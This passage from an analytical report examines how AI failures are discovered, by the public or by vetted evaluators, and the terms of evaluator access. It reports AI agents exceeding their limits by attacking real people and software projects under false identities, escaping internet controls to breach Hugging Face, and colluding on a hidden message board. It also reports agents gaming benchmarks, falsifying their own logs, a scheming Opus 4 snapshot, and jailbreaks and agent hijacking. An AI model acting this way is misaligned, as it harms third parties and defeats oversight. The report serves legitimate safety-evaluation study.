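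Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card published on LessWrong, accepts this reasoning but considers the policy a serious mistake. If users know that hidden limits exist, anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. The commentary argues that a visible restriction would do less harm even if it affected ten times as many requests.

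Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy late on 10 June. Requests that triggered the limits would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the switch visible to users, and programmers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes how the company had looked for signs that the original limits distressed the model and interviewed it about them. A few outside researchers, shown the draft policy in confidence, could probably have warned Anthropic about the reaction. But a private warning might have carried less weight than complaints from hundreds of angry customers, as happened with the doubts of OpenAI's testers a year earlier.

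Anyone could notice when the visible safeguards reacted to harmless requests. The day after the release, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. Anthropic knew before launch that its filters would block harmless requests, but it chose broad coverage so it could release the model sooner. Its early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions. The protein question got a normal answer a day later, but outsiders had little time to find more examples before the US order took the model offline.

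Anthropic continued to adjust its filters in 2026, updating one classifier on 6 August and announcing in the September system card for Fable 5.1 that the model would help users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It kept the restrictions on frontier AI development. Public use is better suited to finding filters that block too much than filters that block too little, because users know at once when a harmless request has failed, while people who benefit from a lax filter have every reason not to report it.

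### Which failures become known

These cases suggest that the public finds a failure fastest when it affects all users in the same way. GPT-4o flattered people everywhere, and OpenAI acted within three days. Anthropic's bugs affected a changing minority of users in different ways, and Anthropic took about a month to begin fixing the first. Faults that users can hardly see, such as calculator hacking, may never become known incidents.

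The list is also biased in the public's favour. When a tester finds a fault and the developer corrects it before launch, no incident follows and there is often no published account. The failures that remain are those that testers missed or that the developer left in despite their warnings. A fair comparison between testers and the public would also need the developers' internal lists of faults fixed before release.

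Companies also choose how much to disclose. Anthropic said it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. OpenAI published its longer account after withdrawing the update and facing widespread complaints. Companies may have quietly fixed similar faults that annoyed fewer people. And once a fault is known, it is easy to say that a small group could have found it.

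### An espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-known misuse case has a similar limitation, since the developer discovered it and wrote the main account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems.

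According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the roughly 30 targets were in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Claude Code carried out 80 to 90% of the work, from studying the targets to gathering stolen data for removal. The attackers did this by manipulating a commercial product, so the safeguards on ordinary access failed at least for a time.

The automation figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how much it improved the attackers' chances. A state-sponsored group already has skilled people and might have succeeded against the same targets without Claude. Automation clearly saves labour, though. If staff time limited the group's activity, and the model's share of the work took no human time, automating 80% would let the same people run five times as many operations, and automating 90% would let them run ten times as many. In the harm estimate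 used earlier, the model may have mattered more by increasing the number of attempts than by raising the chance that each would succeed.

SecureWorld's account draws on Anthropic's report and on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Press coverage can show that the company stands by its claims, and victims can confirm that someone broke in. Checking the 80 to 90% figure would require the group's conversations with Claude, which Anthropic holds, and preferably the victims' records. Confirming the attribution to China would require further evidence about who controlled the accounts.

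Vetted access might have made the campaign harder, but a well-funded group can set up a company with a plausible purpose and apply. Anthropic could detect the campaign only because it hosted the model. If the weights had been published, the group could have run the model on its own computers, where Anthropic could not monitor its use. Public reports of misuse therefore probably overrepresent hosted models from companies that look for abuse and publish what they find.

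Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, lists both the November 2025 report on the espionage campaign and *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It attaches one of Anthropic's labels for threat groups to the earlier report and 37 to the later one. This doesn't show that misuse increased 37-fold, because the earlier report concerned a single campaign and Anthropic may also have become better at detection. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many accounts the company examined and what fraction of real abuse it catches. If it catches one operation in ten, 37 detected groups would imply several hundred in total. If it catches nearly all of them, the total is not much more than 37.

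A developer that reports a sophisticated attack shows that it is vigilant, and perhaps also that its model is impressive. It has less reason to publicise abuse that went on for months or that a customer discovered first. These incentives don't make the reports false, but they make the published cases a poor sample of all misuse.

### A trial with novices

An experiment can measure how much better people do with a model than without one, which misuse reports usually cannot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

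The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is better evidence about what happens when safeguards fail than about the public product.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. More participants with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

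So few people finished that the main result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models were 6.6%, the rate with them could be from about 2% to 17%. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement, but it could easily have missed a doubling.

Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects by combining results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less confidence than the main comparison. Still, it suggests that models gave some help that the count of finishers was too coarse to show.

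Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs had helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made errors in a task that required exact genetic sequences. A novice may not recognise such an error until the experiment fails.

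These results are for mid-2025 models, and newer ones are more capable. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes an exercise in which six small teams of biologists, each with a specialist in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without plant-disease specialists did better than all three teams that had them. The plans took 16 hours with the model, and graders estimated that they would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. In a separate exercise on chemical weapons, Anthropic found that the model gave significant help to people with chemistry doctorates, but the exercise compared only seven people who had the model with three who had just the internet.

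Anthropic's exercises tested plans written by people with advanced training, whereas Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could make an experiment work in the laboratory. A model could greatly improve written plans while barely helping beginners carry out experiments. Anthropic noted that the chemical plans still faced practical obstacles that the model could not overcome. But it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who would not have to rely on beginners in the laboratory.

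## What vetted evaluators have found

Vetted evaluators' case reports from 2025 and 2026 include some failures that a skilled customer could have found and others that required special access to find.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave Apollo Research an early snapshot to test for scheming. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. For example, it fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. In the system card for the finished model, Anthropic reported that later training had largely fixed the problem.

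Customers could not have found this, because Anthropic never offered them the snapshot. The case is good evidence that early testing can warn a developer in time. It is weaker evidence about how the released model behaved in ordinary use, because Apollo's advice concerned only the snapshot and many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at all costs.

### Government tests of safeguards

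In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system's design, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

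At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI cites the project as an example of rapid feedback that helped it fix such problems. Any customer could have attacked the same product, but few are experts in both conventional security and AI agents. Someone expert only in conventional security might have concluded that there was nothing worth reporting.

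The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic let UK and US government testers attack its safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak the testers found had led it to restructure the safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

AISI also measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In Anthropic's open demonstration, members of the public needed an estimated 3,700 hours in total to produce one universal jailbreak. The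 targets and conditions were too different for a direct comparison, but a few experts with permission to keep attacking can find a universal jailbreak within a working day. Members of the public who attacked a live product in the same way could lose their accounts.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability mainly through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, and cyber ranges, in which it has to work its way through a simulated computer network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, found a significant improvement on cyber ranges, the harder of the two.

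Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level challenges, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended company. An ordinary user could not have repeated the test because Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners.

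GPT-5.5 soon completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

These results were also soon out of date. In AISI's May tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

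AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results in December 2026. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 32-step corporate network | 3 of 10 |
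| GPT-5.5 | 32-step corporate network | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, not counting one that an infrastructure problem cut short. That result would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%, so it is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten runs. But a mistake in the network's configuration let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The range had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

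Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Many individuals could afford that, so an ordinary user's main obstacles would be the model's safeguards and the lack of a realistic network to test on. The finding was useful to people who could not run the test themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

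### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish

Some evaluations leave a wide range of possible answers. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half.

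In June 2026, METR estimated $h$ for GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR considered neither figure robust. For example, suppose a model honestly completes 40% of 16-hour tasks and passes another 30% by cheating. Its success rate at that length is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below 16 hours, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above 16 hours. When a suite contains few longer tasks, the higher estimate depends heavily on extending the curve beyond the data.

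GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so a customer could have caught it cheating on a particular task. But measuring how cheating affected its time horizon requires many tasks with known human completion times, and someone has to check how the model got each passing score. AISI, like METR, has found cheating, and reported in July 2026 that it occurred in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Ten runs that reached real targets

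Later that month, AISI discovered that some models it was testing had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a capture-the-flag challenge on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

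Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This undermines the estimate, which assumes independence, that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Most of the actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort. The counts are therefore better evidence that this behaviour can happen than of how often it would happen elsewhere.

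AISI had created unusually permissive conditions. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access, and it had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. OpenAI points out that the instructions did list the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

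Follow-up experiments suggest that the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript of the most serious case. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Every replay began after the agent had gone a long way towards the attack, so the 83% is not an estimate for ordinary runs.

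AISI's own study used simulated versions of the original test. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when it had said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

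Mythos 5 treated the targets in these replications as simulated, and they were, but Järviniemi and colleagues focus on its reasons, which were invalid. A model that reaches a convenient conclusion by bad reasoning could do the same when the targets are real people, as had already happened in July.

An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol had its cyber filters on. But another GitHub user flagged the agent's code as malicious while the agent was still at work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That user could see an attack on a software project but would have had no way of knowing that it came from a model in a government test.

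AISI made the clearest changes afterwards. It tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that could flag or block actions during a test, as well as checks that tasks were solvable as intended. CyberScoop reports that Irregular had also told OpenAI about models exceeding their testing boundaries. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour AISI found immediately. Even if that is true, it does not help an outside tester who uses the model without those systems.

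### GPT-6 Astra before release

AISI used what it learned from the incident to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This time the whole test ran inside a simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

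Finding failures this common does not require many testers. If runs are independent, one tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack within nine runs of Astra or 46 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had the advantage of a model without filters and a simulation designed around a failure it already knew about.

AISI also tested whether its instructions had caused this behaviour. It rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relied on agents to ask before doing something risky would therefore also need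 someone available to answer.

AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. OpenAI's normal safeguards are also designed to block this kind of attack, so a customer using the released model would probably have seen a blocked request, and could not have learned how the model behaves when the safeguards fail.

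OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI announced these results. On 9 September, it added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI acknowledged a related weakness in its own approach. Past incidents help testers look for similar failures, but finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open technical problem.

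### The records behind the Hugging Face attack

No public tester could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because it began in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents were running with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and could examine what the agents had done to its systems, but OpenAI had most of the evidence about how they had organised the attack, and why.

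Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying that evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, or search the company's systems directly.

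OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one set up a message board in a software store they all used, and about 1,200 eventually took part. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these agents were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

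METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The messages suggest that stealing the answers was not the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not perform this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

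The records also suggest that many agents looked for a way to cheat because they had no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, and many agents given these impossible tasks kept searching for another way to succeed. This finding is useful to test designers and would have been hard to reach without reading the agents' reasoning.

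Even internal records need checking when a model can tamper with them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained clear evidence that an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden cases. A developer that relies on transcripts to monitor its agents would have the same problem.

A customer with GPT-5.6 Sol could have found out that a single agent cheats when it faces an impossible task. To reproduce the collaboration, the customer would have had to run a very large number of agents with a shared way to communicate and without the usual cyber filters. Even that test would have lacked the model that most of the original agents were copies of, because OpenAI never intended to sell it.

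### Reviews that were short and failures they missed

METR's investigation would have been much weaker if it had ended on schedule. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample probably overrepresented agents that took part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts from the first set. METR estimates that its final data covered a little over 90% of activity on the board, and says it significantly expanded and revised its report.

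Six days was also far too little time to read the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they sometimes overlooked data, invented differences between datasets or accepted the attackers' own justifications. METR saw no specific case of deliberate deception, but was not confident it would have noticed one. It estimates that the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, so most outside researchers could not have repeated it even with the same records.

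The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. To answer such questions, METR would want to run the models involved and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has since agreed to an eight-week investigation of separate incidents at Anthropic, with access to transcripts from outside the period of those incidents.

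METR also acknowledges a pressure on its independence. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Evaluators can also examine a model closely and still miss its most important failure. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon around the same time, but a test of how long a task one agent can finish would not reveal what hundreds of agents do when they find each other. METR learned about this behaviour from internal records only after the attack.

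AISI was also unprepared for what Mythos 5 did in July. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A general security alarm, rather than the people or software running the evaluation, exposed the behaviour. The institute then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar incidents. It already had these transcripts, but before the alarm nobody had known to search them for attacks on real people.

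## The terms on which outsiders get access

The developer of a closed model usually decides who may test more than the public product, what they see, how long they have and how much of the evidence they may publish. OpenAI, for example, decided how long METR could spend investigating the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Office, however, has powers to demand access.

### What developers have given evaluators

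OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. It named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It also said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to include. A company's own survey answers are good evidence of which organisations got access, but weaker evidence of how useful that access was.

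METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, but METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release, so it can cover models that are never released to the public.

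Evaluators often get much less. Hurel and colleagues cite a UK government policy paper from September 2025, which found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". Companies worried about commercial secrets and security, and had no established way to share the information. Hurel and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that developers' policies varied widely and that some gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

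After interviewing researchers in 2023, Bucknall and Trager wrote that there was "little clarity" about which functions of a research service would be most useful. This made it harder for researchers to know what to ask for. Researchers have since produced detailed lists, and a few organisations, mostly specialist evaluators and government institutes, have obtained far more access than the interviewees had.

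### Three levels of access

The most detailed list of these terms comes from Charnock and colleagues, who compiled it in January 2026 from published evaluation reports, existing standards, research papers and discussions with experts. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time to test it, each of which a developer can grant or withhold. The information covers training data, the settings in which the model runs, the developer's own test results and its safeguards.

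A developer can share its test results in more or less detail. METR once received only an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can learn of a conflict from such an attestation, but not whether the company's tests were good. With full reports and transcripts, the evaluator could check whether a low score was due to the model's limited abilities or to a poor test.

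Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with chains of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, description of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Also internal test methods and detailed settings | Also a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
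| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or when a release depends on the result |

Even at AL1, testers get far more access than the public. They can query a helpful-only model, switch off the filters and try earlier checkpoints, which someone using a chat page cannot do.

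The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for their models. The Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. It describes "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods as three standards that could count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not necessarily amount to compliance.

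Some evaluators had too little time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the same paper they give the figure as one week, and say the same of Claude Sonnet 4. A working week is a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1. If testers hold conversations at a steady rate and see no failures, the lowest failure rate they can rule out after one week is four times as high as after four weeks.

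The lost time also limits which tests evaluators can run. In three weeks or less, they usually have to rely on existing benchmarks and prompts, because they do not have time to design a new test, build the software for it and repeat the runs that went wrong. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release something quite different from what the evaluators tested.

Developers can partly make up for a short test by giving evaluators deeper access. If evaluators can read token probabilities, they need fewer samples for the same precision. But Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can generally replace another. Evaluators who have every document about a model but can only ask it questions may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

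Developers have a reason to withhold even token probabilities, because these can reveal how the model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others on this problem, which follows from how a model computes its logits. In the last step, it multiplies a list $x$ of $d$ internal values by a fixed matrix $W$:

$$z = Wx$$

The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, but if $d$ is 5,000, every set of logits lies in a space of at most 5,000 dimensions. Someone who collects enough complete sets can therefore estimate $d$ by counting how many are linearly independent. This reveals part of a design that the company keeps secret, though it does not give them a copy of the model.

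Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide AL2 now. They expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but in January 2026 they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The experiments described earlier support AL2 more strongly than AL3. Fine-tuning, which AL2 allows, reliably recovered knowledge that other methods missed. Tools that read activations require AL3 and often helped auditors less than better prompts did.

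### Security risks from letting evaluators in

The main objection to deeper access is that evaluators could leak or misuse what they receive. Hurel and colleagues examined this objection in a RUSI report of May 2026, which draws on three workshops and individual consultations. These involved 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. Google, which has an interest in limiting access, supported the project, although the report states that the views in it are not necessarily Google's.

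They identify seven categories of risk. Three involve stealing or altering a model: taking the model, reconstructing its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it, and manipulating its behaviour. The others are jailbreaks, accidental exposure of sensitive material, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. Any of them could lead to someone using the model to cause real harm.

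The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The executive summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from evaluation data and reading a model's internals from changing them. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

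| Type of access | Model theft | Manipulation | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Ordinary queries have a high risk rating for jailbreaks, but every customer of a model already on sale can send them, so a few more vetted testers with the same access would add very little to that risk. The rating matters more before release, or when testers receive a version without safeguards.

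The paper ranks changing a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' view that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They may differ partly because the paper's matrix puts fine-tuning in the same row as full power to rewrite the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers cannot corrupt the version that customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. The remaining danger is that the evaluator, or someone with the evaluator's password, uses the altered copy to do harm. This risk is serious for a model with dangerous abilities, but the developer can reduce it by logging what the evaluator does.

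The report's ratings are indicative, and some of the threats are, by its own account, hypothetical. The report illustrates each risk with a real incident, but these incidents did not generally involve evaluators. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those researchers received the model itself, whereas most evaluators today test a model that stays on the developer's computers. None of the report's examples shows an evaluator stealing or misusing a hosted frontier model. But companies disclose few incidents, so this is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

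Most of the proposed protections are standard in computer security. Developers can run tests in isolated environments that block exports, limit each evaluator to what the task requires, and issue credentials that expire automatically. Both sides can log and review sessions, screen staff, and agree in advance how quickly an evaluator must report a dangerous ability. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to both parties, so an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to become safe to admit.

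Some of these protections would also favour established organisations. One is a security assessment of evaluators before they get access, which a firm with security staff could pass much more easily than two academics and a doctoral student. Charnock and colleagues point out that supervising evaluators also takes up developers' staff time. They suggest appointing a coordinator for each evaluation and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every arrangement from the beginning.

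### Protection for testers without a contract

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) is about people who test public products without an agreement with the developer. Someone checking whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice may have to break its terms of service, and the company could close their account or sue. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for both a legal safe harbour, which rules out lawsuits, and a technical one, which rules out account suspensions.

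A company can promise not to sue testers simply by changing its terms. A technical safe harbour, which protects honest testers from suspension, is harder to provide because the company has to tell them apart from attackers who send the same messages and could also claim to be researchers. The company could ask testers to register first, but then it would again be choosing who may test. An independent body could choose the testers instead, or hear appeals from people whose accounts the company had closed.

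*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and a way of passing each report to everyone it concerns. The last proposal matters because an attack on one developer's model often works on another's, as Gray Swan's contests showed. A tester who reports a flaw only to the company whose product they used may leave several other models exposed.

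Developers have adopted parts of these ideas, mostly for testers they have chosen or for flaws they have specified. Anthropic's invitation to people outside its bounty programme covered only certain universal jailbreaks, and Gray Swan's contests cover only behaviours the organisers have selected. Neither arrangement would cover a pharmacist who notices that a chatbot keeps giving wrong doses.

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues were still recommending that contracts between developers and evaluators include safe-harbour clauses. Such a clause would protect an evaluator who already had permission to test, but people without a contract need a promise that covers every user.

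### Employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, Apollo Research argued that outsiders need such access because many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* describes an example from John Steidley of the research group Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, its developer may have made it safer in general, or may have trained it to pass that test. Only someone who can see the training data and records can tell which.

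OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. They differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will assess | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
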